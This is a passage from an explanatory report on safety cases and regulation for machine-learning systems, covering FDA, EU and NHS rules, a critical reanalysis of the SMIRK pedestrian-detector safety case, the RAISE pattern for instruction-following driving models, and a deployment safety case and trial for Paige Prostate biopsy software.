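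Benchmarks can't show how real clinicians and patients will use a device, so a second stage would confirm its performance in more realistic conditions. The options range from testing on old patient records, to "shadow deployment" in a working clinic where the outputs don't affect care, to a prospective clinical study. FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". The median clinician seems a lower bar than the UN's "competent and careful" driver, since half of all clinicians are below the median.

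The 26 questions in the paper cover the risk axes, testing, monitoring, outside suppliers and agents that carry out several steps on their own. Among other things, FDA asks:

- whether functions for patients are riskier than the same functions for professionals, since patients may be less able to spot a mistake
- how large the clinical studies should be
- how a manufacturer should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model
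- whether model developers would voluntarily give FDA confidential information that device makers could then cite
- whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards

The last question may matter most. Innolitics argues strongly for trading studies before launch for monitoring afterwards, because a study tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The trade would also save its clients money. Lenz notes that FDA has offered similar flexibility before but has been reluctant to grant it in practice. Monitoring also depends on somebody learning that the software was wrong. A bad insulin dose may show up within hours, but a missed tumour may not be discovered for years, and by then the software may have made the same mistake with many other patients.

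Lenz also objects that the paper discusses how to test a device without explaining how to write the requirements that the tests should check. Makers of pedestrian detectors face the same lack of a specification. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the discussion paper doesn't settle which generative functions are devices or how its grid relates to Classes I to III.

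RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA's consultation, which closed in October, drew more than 500 comments with competing views. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It fears that the grid could become an unofficial new classification system, in which small differences in wording lead to very different obligations. It also opposes treating every function for patients as higher risk, and prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency".

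Hospitals and doctors were more concerned about who would be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This argument is reasonable for flaws in the model but less convincing for problems caused by how a hospital uses it, which the developer may never see.

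The dispute over monitoring had already come up in an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices. The industry group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provided "robust mechanisms" and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wanted oversight after launch to focus on higher-risk devices and warned that rural and safety-net hospitals lacked resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

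The FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on marketing submissions and life-cycle management for AI devices in general. Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could still be months or years away.

### The European Union: two laws, one assessment

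The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software largely by the decisions it informs. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government designates to assess products. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. The manufacturer can then apply the CE mark and sell the device across the EU. Software that interprets blood or tissue samples usually comes under a separate EU regulation with its own classes.

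The AI Act of 2024 applies in addition to medical device law. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is both a medical device, or a safety component of one, and required by device law to be assessed by a notified body. Most diagnostic AI meets both conditions. This classification doesn't change the device's medical class, so a tool that is high-risk under the AI Act can still be in class IIa, which device law treats as fairly modest risk.

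Many of the AI Act's requirements resemble those that device makers already meet under medical device law, including risk management, technical documentation and evidence of accuracy. The Act is more explicit than device law about the quality of training data, automatic logs and human oversight. It also requires the hospital, as the "deployer", to follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. Manufacturers can combine the paperwork for both laws, and one notified body can check compliance with both.

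The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the start date for its high-risk rules on AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. In December it proposed a larger change, which would move medical devices into a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Legislators would instead introduce such requirements through device law. Device makers had complained of duplication, but the change would make the extra protections depend on later legislation.

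### England: a safety case from each side

A manufacturer must register a medical device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency before selling it in Great Britain. The device also needs a UKCA mark, the British conformity mark, or, under transitional arrangements, the EU's CE mark. An outside body must assess higher-risk devices, as in the EU.

The National Health Service in England has separate standards for health IT. DCB0129 requires a safety case from the manufacturer, and DCB0160 requires one from the organisation that deploys the system. Sujan and colleagues singled out these requirements in their review of British industries. Both standards have a basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They cover health IT whether or not it is a medical device, so a decision-support tool that falls outside device law can still need two safety cases.

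Each organisation must keep a hazard log, which records every hazard with its causes, controls and remaining risk. It must also write a clinical safety case report, using this evidence to argue that the system is safe enough. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management, oversees the work and approves the report.

The manufacturer and the hospital write separate safety cases because each can know about different hazards. The maker of a chest X-ray tool can measure how often the tool misses a collapsed lung, and explain in its DCB0129 safety case how the software handles a blurred image. It can't know that one hospital's old portable scanner produces unusually dark images, or that nobody watches the alert screen at night. The hospital has to find those hazards and deal with them in its DCB0160 safety case. It also has to check that the manufacturer's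 assumptions hold on its own wards, which is difficult if the manufacturer discloses little about the model.

The 2018 versions of both standards contain no specific requirements for machine learning, and NHS England has since begun reviewing them. More seriously, neither requires an outside regulator to approve the safety case before clinicians start using the software. Under the UN rules for driverless cars, by contrast, a national authority assesses the manufacturer's safety argument before approval.

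### Reporting guidelines

These files often include published studies as evidence, and a reviewer can't judge a study that omits how the researchers chose patients or which software version they tested. Researchers, editors and clinicians have therefore written checklists of what authors should report. Four of these checklists cover different stages of a clinical tool's development.

| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what authors should report |
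|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a model that predicts a diagnosis or a future outcome | Source of the data, sample size, missing data and performance |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Comparison of a diagnostic tool's results with a trusted reference diagnosis | How researchers chose patients, divided the data and set the reference diagnosis |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small, early evaluation of decision support in live clinical use | How clinicians used the tool, when they disagreed with it, and any safety problems |
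| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial of care that involves AI | Software version, handling of poor inputs, and how outputs affected decisions |

A study can fully follow its reporting guideline and still show that a tool is dangerous. If researchers find that a cancer detector misses four tumours in ten, they satisfy STARD-AI by reporting the result in full. They can also comply after testing the tool on too few patients, or on patients unlike those a hospital plans to use it for, as long as they describe what they did. CONSORT-AI asks researchers to report any analysis of the software's errors, but if they did none, they can comply by explaining why. A trial could therefore meet the guideline without showing a safety engineer which patients the software fails.

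## How is the safety case for a learned pedestrian detector built?

Engineers using AMLAS build the safety case for a learned component in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. They start with the hazards of the whole system, work down to the training images, and then work back up to tests of the finished system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete public safety case for SMIRK, software that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues also released the code, images and test records. Their detector was a small off-the-shelf network that was never trained or tested on images of real roads, so its scores don't show what current detectors can do. But anyone can check the argument against the released evidence, which doesn't support some of its claims.

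The six stages produce 34 documents, and each stage adds one part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, provide a safety argument pattern for each part, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular product. The claim in the first pattern is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, and the developer fills in the component, the requirements and the environment. The pattern also includes the assumption that engineers working on the whole vehicle have identified the right requirements. If those engineers overlooked a hazard, a developer could complete all six stages without noticing.

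### Scoping: one road, two hazards

SMIRK's operational design domain is a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields on either side, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The requirements don't cover people sitting or lying on the road. The team chose these simple conditions so that it could finish a whole safety case.

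The car has a radar and one camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network. If the network finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check for absurdities such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes only if its combined confidence is high enough, and always at full force.

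At a workshop, the project partners identified two potentially fatal hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about ghost braking.

Those ratings favour a design that misses some extra pedestrians in order to prevent ghost braking, and SMIRK is designed this way. The rating for missed pedestrians is open to challenge, because an emergency brake matters most when the driver is not looking at the road.

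### Requirements: turning hazards into numbers

The top-level requirement is that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian. In stage 2, the team split this into two requirements. The detector must identify pedestrians, and it must reject false alarms that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement causes trouble later because it equates "unlike the training data" with "not a pedestrian", when a real person can look unlike anyone in the training images.

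The team then set six numerical limits:

- The detector finds pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy.
- It misses no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces no more than one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
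- It processes at least ten images a second.

Further requirements cover robustness. The detector must work whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose.

Some of these numbers follow from the vehicle's speed and braking. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range, and the team checked the four-second trigger against braking distances. The error limits have a weaker basis. The 93 per cent figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted others from earlier research on pedestrian detection. The team tested whether SMIRK could work with these limits, but did not derive them from a tolerable number of deaths or collisions. By contrast, the stop-sign example that Paterson and colleagues work through starts from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. SMIRK's safety case therefore contains little to explain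 why missing 7 per cent of pedestrians is safe enough.

Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements individually, compared their findings at a meeting and checked the corrections. This kind of review can catch a vague or missing requirement, but it is less likely to catch an error in a number that everyone took from the same source.

### Data: four criteria and eight figures

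AMLAS requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. Verification data stay out of use until the developers think the model is ready for release. All three sets have to meet requirements based on four criteria:

- **Relevant** data resemble what the component will meet in use. SMIRK's images all show a suitable road from the position of the car's own camera.
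- **Complete** data cover the full range of conditions. SMIRK's requirements include every type of pedestrian in the domain, speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and distances from 10 to 100 metres.
- **Balanced** data contain enough examples of each kind. SMIRK's requirements mention sex, age, and images with and without pedestrians.
- **Accurate** data have correct labels. The box around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension.

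The team generated all its images in a simulator whose catalogue contained three women, three men, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure made 616 scripted walks across or along the road. The team represented everything that is not a pedestrian with a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder, each of which crossed the road 20 times. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes these shapes as grey. The simulator supplied exact labels, so there were none of the human labelling errors that a real project would have to control.

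Men make up 50 per cent of the pedestrian figures in the combined training and verification data, women 37.5 per cent and children 12.5 per cent. The corresponding shares of Swedish pedestrian deaths were 57, 31 and 12 per cent, and the team raised the share of women to reduce possible bias. It then divided the data by figure. The network trained on two men and one woman, all in ordinary clothes, while the child and the construction worker appeared only in the verification data. Verification therefore tests the network on unfamiliar people, but the training data are less balanced and complete than the combined data. Even the combined data have a gap, as the scripts move pedestrians at 1 to 4 metres per second and include nobody standing still.

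The shapes are a larger weakness. A real camera would record animals, bins, signposts and shadows, but a simulator contains only what somebody adds to it. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their evidence about ghost braking, and they leave open how developers should specify such examples for simulated data.

### Learning: a detector and a second network to check it

In stage 4 of AMLAS, developers are expected to log each decision about the model and the reasons for it. Borg and colleagues chose YOLOv5s, a network with about 7.5 million adjustable parameters, because it offered a good balance of speed and accuracy. The network gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the team had to choose a threshold, the minimum score that counts as a detection. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians but produces more false positives. The team chose 0.448, which gave one false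 positive per 1,000 images on development data held out from training.

The threshold did not generalize to new shapes. On the internal test data, which contained cones and spheres, the pedestrian detector produced 4.2 false positives per 1,000 images. SMIRK therefore depends on its second network, an anomaly detector that checks for out-of-distribution inputs.

This network is an autoencoder. It compresses a picture of the detected object into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Because it has learned to do this only with the training images, it should rebuild familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the picture contains m pixel values, xⱼ is an original value and x′ⱼ is the rebuilt one, the error is:

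E = (1/m) × Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²

SMIRK rejects the detection if E is above 0.004.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a shape on the road altered too little of the image to stand out. The team therefore cropped the image to the detected object and stretched the crop to a standard size. The autoencoder was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK switches it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The designers also added the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under which SMIRK ignores a rejected object for the rest of the encounter, so one mistaken rejection can stop the car from braking for a person at all.

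The anomaly detector, a risk control against ghost braking, seemed to work very well on the internal test data, but the pedestrians in those images were a man and a woman in ordinary clothes, much like the figures in the training data. It rejected every shape and cut false positives to 0.12 per 1,000 images, while missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose only from 173 to 193.

### Verification: what 208,884 images showed

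In stage 5, engineers from a partner company that had not helped develop the network tested it on 208,884 new images of a woman in business clothes, the child, the construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
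| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well inside the limit. Neither version of SMIRK meets every requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the version with the anomaly detector does. At least 99 per cent of five-image sequences must pass, but 2.3 per cent failed with that version. The results table gives the failure limit as 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, with no explanation, and both limits remain in the 2023 journal version. Without the anomaly detector, the system meets the sequence requirement but fails the one on false positives.

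The failed sequences also show that the misses occur close together. One miss in five images is allowed, so isolated misses would not have failed any sequence, but the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses and nearly 3,300 failed sequences.

#### False positives

The false-positive rate needs care because it includes boxes that contain part of a real person. The team counted a detection as a false positive if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box was less than half the total area the two boxes cover. The anomaly detector rejected every shape, so the false positives that remained were badly placed boxes around pedestrians, for whom braking would be the right response.

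The other reason is that 97 per cent of the images showed a pedestrian. Subtracting the pedestrian scenarios from the published totals leaves 1,000 images of shapes, and the detector alone mistook 456 of them for pedestrians. Its overall rate of false positives looks low only because the test contained so few shapes, much as a diagnostic tool's predictive value depends on how many of the people tested are ill. The anomaly detector eliminated all 456 errors, but the shapes were plain grey solids, so this is not strong evidence that it would reject a deer.

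#### Missed pedestrians

The cost of the anomaly detector was very uneven.

| Figure | Images showing the figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most misses of the child happened at distances over 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply and the child fills only a few pixels. The misses of the construction worker are more worrying. The published tables label his row "males", but he is the only man in the verification data, so the effect of his sex cannot be separated from that of his clothes. His clothes are the more likely cause, because on the internal test data the anomaly detector added only ten misses for a man in ordinary clothes and eleven for a woman. The anomaly detector seems to have worked as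 designed and rejected him because he did not resemble the training data.

All the extra misses happened within 50 metres, as the totals for greater distances did not change. The three figures made the same walks, so the worker should appear in about a third of the 87,012 images that show a pedestrian within 50 metres, or about 29,000. The anomaly detector added 2,546 misses of him, so SMIRK missed him in an estimated 8.8 per cent of those images. That is above the 7 per cent limit, which SMIRK is supposed to meet whatever a pedestrian looks like.

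Borg and colleagues did not report this. They checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK missed only 0.8 per cent of them within 50 metres. Their log of known errors includes distant children, people partly outside the picture and the anomaly detector's problems at close range, but not the construction worker.

Paterson and colleagues describe the AMLAS stages as a loop, so after such a finding at verification, developers go back to revise the requirements or collect more data. SMIRK's developers could have added construction workers to the training images and retrained both networks. They would then have needed new pedestrian figures for verification, but the simulator's catalogue contained only eight figures.

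SMIRK's tests were also less demanding than those AMLAS calls for. Paterson and colleagues want verification data chosen with an "adversarial mindset", including extra realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. Where possible, they also want formal verification, a mathematical proof that small changes to an image cannot change the answer, although current methods cannot handle many of the large networks that industry uses. SMIRK's verification images came from the same scripts as its training images, with different pedestrian figures. The 208,884 images represent fewer than 1,900 simulated crossings and walks, and only three people. One unusual outfit exposed a serious weakness, so a wider range of clothing might well have exposed others.

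### Deployment: 25 pedestrians and two collisions

Stage 6 tests the component inside the whole system, since detection scores alone cannot show whether the car will stop in time. The team listed the main ways an encounter with a pedestrian can vary, such as the person's appearance, position and direction and the speed of the car, which gave 2,430 combinations. The team then chose 25 scenarios with a method that aims to include every pair of values at least once, for example a child together with a fast car. Another 13 scenarios used shapes.

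SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it started braking for all 25 pedestrians as soon as the radar predicted a collision within four seconds. The car avoided 23 of them, including the construction worker in all four of his scenarios. It hit the other two:

- A woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). The car hit her at 15.99 metres per second.
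- Another woman was 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 metres per second (40 km/h). The car slowed to 3.1 metres per second before it hit her.

Both scenarios count as passes because SMIRK only had to start braking. This is consistent with the top-level requirement, under which SMIRK must brake before an imminent collision and some collisions are considered unavoidable. But a reader who saw only the list of passed tests would not know that the car had hit anyone.

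Borg and colleagues note that the car barely lost speed before the first collision but do not say why. UN Regulation No. 152 requires automatic emergency brakes to slow a car at a rate of at least 5 m/s². At that rate, a car that began braking 20 metres from the woman should have slowed to about 10 metres per second. A fault in the brakes, the timing or the simulation would matter to the safety case.

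The scenarios may cover less than the team intended. In 14 of the 25, the car started at less than 36 km/h, about half the top speed in the domain. Some starting speeds also differ from the test plan. In one scenario, the car was meant to travel at 15 to 20 metres per second, but the results table lists its initial speed as 3.73. If the table is right, the tests missed some of the pairs they were meant to include.

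Stage 6 must also cover what the system does when the component fails. In SMIRK, when the anomaly detector rejects an object, the car does not brake and the driver remains in control. This is sensible when the object is a grey cone, but when it is the construction worker, the driver is the only remaining safeguard and gets no sign that SMIRK has rejected the worker, because the system has no display.

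The argument also depends on work that nobody did. *SMIRK*, the code repository kept by RISE, the Swedish research institute that led the project, assumes that the rest of the car's development complies with ISO 26262 and that a developer can vouch for the outside software tools. It forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles. These limits are reasonable for a research project, but a manufacturer would have to replace each assumption with evidence.

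### Driving models that follow instructions

AMLAS suits a component like SMIRK's detector, which is trained on labelled examples, does one job and doesn't change after training. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with such conventional models, not generative ones such as large language models. Some newer driving systems fall between the two. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and written or spoken instructions, and produces both driving actions and an explanation in words. It has to determine whether to follow an instruction, such as a passenger telling it to overtake.

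In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose a method for building safety cases for vision-language-action (VLA) driving models. They apply it to SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator using a camera. They argue that earlier methods don't cover a new source of hazards, the instructions given to the car. An instruction to reverse is harmless in an empty car park but may be deadly if a child is behind the car, so nobody can classify instructions as safe or dangerous without knowing the situation.

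The RAISE method begins with a conventional hazard analysis. The team listed nine situations, such as waiting at an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. It then added a list of "safe events", which hazard analysis normally leaves out. These describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction, and they have no risk rating because they are not hazardous.

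The two lists lead to two argument patterns. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim by situation, and the developer then has to find evidence for every branch. The second pattern is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues justify the second mainly by the need to reach the destination without collecting penalty points in the simulator. It also matters for safety, because a car that ignores a passenger's warning to stop could hurt someone.

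An AMLAS safety case covers whether a component gives the right output for an image, while a RAISE safety case covers whether the whole car responds properly to a request in a particular situation. RAISE is a better fit for a model that goes from images to actions, because such a model may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. Tests of the car's behaviour then have to provide much of the evidence that SMIRK's developers got from counting detections. Those tests were the least extensive part of SMIRK's safety case, with 25 scenarios compared with 208,884 images.

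So far RAISE provides the structure of an argument but little of its content. Yu and colleagues set no limit on how often the car may obey a dangerous instruction, and they report no test results to support the claims in their diagrams. They use a single claim, that SimLingo processes camera information properly, to cover everything that SMIRK's developers needed 34 documents to argue. They suggest their work could guide engineers at companies such as Toyota, Tesla and Waymo, but those engineers would still have to write the numerical requirements and design the tests.

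They would also need many more situations than the nine manoeuvres, which cover only the basics of driving, because passengers can phrase a request in many ways, leave out important details or try to trick the car. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, hostile instructions and conflicting inputs to future work. A passenger who says "go now" at a junction may have seen a gap in the traffic or missed a cyclist, and the patterns do not yet give developers a way to show that the car can tell the difference.

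## How are safety cases built for clinical tools?

Developers can also use AMLAS for clinical software, but it assumes somebody has already identified the hazards of the whole system. In a hospital, that system includes laboratories, record systems and staff. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, a supplement to AMLAS for England's health service, therefore asks manufacturers to begin with the patient's path through care and to involve the clinicians who work along it. Clinicians should also help write the safety requirements, judge the training data and choose scenarios for the final tests. The supplement warns that a model can score well overall even if its training data contained too few examples of rare conditions for it to recognise them. It also tells the manufacturer and the hospital to agree on who will monitor the software once it is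 in use.

Two published cases show how this works. Paige Prostate looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, where pathologists usually agree on whether cancer is present. The AI Clinician recommends drug doses for sepsis, where experts disagree about the best treatment.

### Following a biopsy through the hospital

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses the use of Paige Prostate at one of three NHS trusts trying it out. The software already had a UKCA mark, but the team, which included two employees of its maker, Paige, wanted to know what could still go wrong in a particular hospital.

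One safety case for software that analyses prostate biopsies began with a map of the workflow. A clinician takes needle biopsies from the prostate. A laboratory slices and stains the tissue, then scans the slides. The software analyses the slides that have the standard stain. A pathologist examines the same slides and can click an "AI button" to see the software's output before making the diagnosis.

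The software's detector labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it puts a crosshair on the spot most likely to contain cancer, and a tissue map fades out everything that looks benign. A second network then grades the cancer with a Gleason score, which describes how abnormal the glands look. Scores normally run from 6 to 10, and doctors also use a simpler scale of Grade Groups from 1 to 5. Higher grades usually mean faster-growing cancer, but pathologists often disagree about which grade to assign.

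Paige trained the detector on whole slides that pathology reports had described as benign or cancerous, without outlines of the tumours. Because these labels didn't show where the cancer was, the detector can correctly classify a slide as cancerous but identify the wrong location.

### Five guidewords and eight hazards

The team looked for hazards using a method derived from safety studies of chemical plants, in which engineers follow each flow of material and ask how it could depart from what the designers intended. In the software version, analysts follow flows of information and apply five guidewords to each one: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect.

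An omission meant a missed cancer, and a commission, which is doing something unintended, meant a false alarm. A late output meant a delayed result, but the team could find no sensible meaning for an early one. The "incorrect" category covered slides that the software rightly flagged as cancerous but described wrongly, and it accounted for five of the eight hazards.

| Hazard | Guideword | Probability | Severity | Risk |
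|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: cancer missed on a slide | Omission | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2: benign slide flagged as suspicious | Commission | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H3: crosshair on benign tissue | Incorrect | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4: tissue map shows only part of the tumour | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5: tissue map shows the tumour and some benign tissue | Incorrect | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
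| H6: tissue map shows only benign tissue | Incorrect | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H7: Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Incorrect | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| H8: late or missing result | Late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

Several of these happened during the deployment. In one patient, the software flagged a slide of benign, inflamed tissue, although he had cancer elsewhere in the prostate. In another, it correctly flagged a slide with a 0.6-millimetre tumour but put the crosshair on benign tissue. The tissue map showed the tumour, along with some benign areas. In a third, the software gave a Gleason score of 8 and the pathologist gave 7. Jia and colleagues call this kind of disagreement a discrepancy, not an error, because more than one score may be reasonable.

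### How a privacy measure created a hazard

The team then applied the same guidewords to the flow of data between the hospital's computer systems. This hospital did not want Paige's software to have direct access to patients' identities, so it removed them before sending the slides for analysis. A chain of systems, including a tool that translated messages between them, then had to return the results to the right patients. The guideword "incorrect" led the team to identify what it calls an information mismatch, in which slide images and patients do not correspond.

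Suppose two men have biopsies on the same day, one has cancer, and the software analyses both sets of slides correctly. If their results are swapped, the man with cancer gets an all-clear and the healthy man gets a false alarm. A perfect detector would not prevent this, and tests of its accuracy would not reveal it. The hazard table therefore lists a mismatch between patient and result as a cause of both H1 and H2.

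The hospital's IT specialists built a control called contextual launch. The laboratory's record system generates a unique web link for each patient, and the pathologist opens the results through that link. The pathologist therefore does not have to look up an anonymous case in a second system, where it would be easy to pick the wrong one. The control still relies on the systems to attach the right slides to the link.

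Jia and colleagues judged that the extra control roughly offset the extra danger, and left the risks of H1 and H2 at the levels the manufacturer had set during development. They had no count of mismatches to support this. The judgement also applies only to this hospital, since the other two trusts connected the software differently. If the hospital adopts the software permanently, it may drop the requirement to remove identities. That would eliminate this cause, which is the kind of control ISO 14971 ranks highest, but it would also give Paige's software access to patients' identities.

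### Why a missed slide need not be a missed cancer

Pathologists diagnose each patient from several slides. At this hospital, the laboratory takes tissue from several areas of the prostate, sets the tissue from each area in a block of wax and cuts three slices at different depths. Two slices go on one slide and the third goes on another. If the software misses cancer on one slide, it may still detect cancer on the other slide from the same area or on slides from elsewhere in the prostate. The pathologist may also see cancer that the software missed.

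This protection is weaker than it looks for a patient with a single tiny tumour. A tumour that is hard to recognise in one slice is probably hard to recognise in the next, and a very small one may not appear in both. If the software misses one cancerous slide in 20, it will probably miss such a tumour in two slides from the same area more often than the 1 in 400 times expected if its errors were independent.

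Looking at many slides also increases the number of false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of benign slides, again independently, the chance of at least one false alarm for a healthy man with eight slides would be:

1 − 0.98⁸ = 15%

### The bow-tie, the ratings and the argument

A bow-tie diagram puts a hazard in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and controls on the right limit the harm if it happens. If all the controls are on the right, nothing is preventing the hazard.

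Jia and colleagues drew one for H3, the misplaced crosshair. The cause is that the detector picks out the wrong area, and testing before release makes this less likely. The possible consequence is that the pathologist overlooks the tumour on that slide. The tissue map helps prevent this by showing every suspicious area, and Paige trains pathologists not to rely on the crosshair alone.

In an earlier study of the software, before it had a tissue map, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer on a slide. The software also flagged the slide as cancerous, but its crosshair was on benign tissue, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. Jia and colleagues nevertheless rate the severity of this hazard (H3) as negligible, because pathologists in the deployment still found the cancer. The tissue map may well make such a mistake rarer, but a missed cancer would be just as serious. They accept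 that the rating would have to change if pathologists began to search the rest of the slide less carefully.

A "low" probability rating means rare or remote, and a "significant" severity rating means death or permanent harm. Together they give a moderate risk, which the team considers acceptable if the benefits justify it. With "medium" probability, the risk would be major, and the hospital would have to reduce it. The probabilities describe how often the software errs, before a pathologist can correct it. Yet the severity of a late result is rated negligible because a pathologist can work without the software. Including the pathologist's role in severity but not in probability makes it hard to tell how much of the safety comes from the software.

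The final step was to draw the argument in GSN. The top claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the software. The next level has separate claims about missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect results and late results. The claims below those are that particular controls deal with particular causes, for example that contextual launch controls information mismatch. The lowest claims have no evidence attached, and each is marked with the diamond that means "to be developed", because the evidence was to come from the wider trial and the hospital's safety team.

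### What happened in the three trusts

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) presents results from that trial, known as Articulate Pro. The trial covered 1,613 cases, of which pathologists reported 1,049 with AI assistance. It began with a baseline phase without the software, followed by a small pilot. In the second-read phase, which produced usable data at two trusts, pathologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing the software's output. In the last phase, they could look at the output at any time.

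The software's effect on diagnosis is clearest in the second-read phase. When the software and the pathologist disagreed in ways the protocol defined as important, the pathologist had to order extra staining or ask a colleague. The diagnosis or grade changed in 21 of 386 cases (5.4 per cent), and five of those changes (1.3 per cent) could have affected care. In one of the five, a benign diagnosis became low-grade cancer, and the patient began active surveillance. In another, a benign diagnosis became a borderline one, which made a repeat biopsy more likely if the patient's blood tests worsened. The other three were changes of grade that affected which treatments doctors would offer or favour.

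The software prompted 19 changes of grade, but only nine ended at the grade it had suggested. In two cases, the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3, the software suggested 4, and the final reported grade was 2. The benefit seems to have come partly from taking a second look, and there was no comparison group that took a second look without the software. It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the new cancer diagnosis. The pathologist had already noticed the tiny suspicious area and would have ordered extra staining, but expected the software to flag it and waited to see.

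Pathologists ordered extra staining, which helps to tell cancer from benign tissue, less often once they had the software throughout. The share of cases with extra staining fell from 39 to 24 per cent at one trust, from 26 to 14 per cent at another and from 40 to 21 per cent at the third. Browning and colleagues present this as a saving, and it may be one if the software resolved real doubts. But the safety case lists extra staining as a control against both missed cancers and false alarms. If the software makes pathologists less likely to order it, a revised safety case should show that they are not skipping tests that would have caught a mistake. Browning and colleagues did not follow patients long enough to find out whether this happened.

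The results also cast doubt on the "low" probability of H2. The software raised at least one false alarm in 22 of 65 benign cases in the second-read phase and in 13 of 127 in the last phase. The rate per slide would be lower, but these per-case rates are hard to describe as rare or remote. Moving H2 up to "medium" would make it a major risk on the team's own scale. Pathologists may reject most false alarms, so that few patients come to harm. If the "low" rating relies on this, it should include the pathologists, and the evidence should measure how well they reject false alarms.

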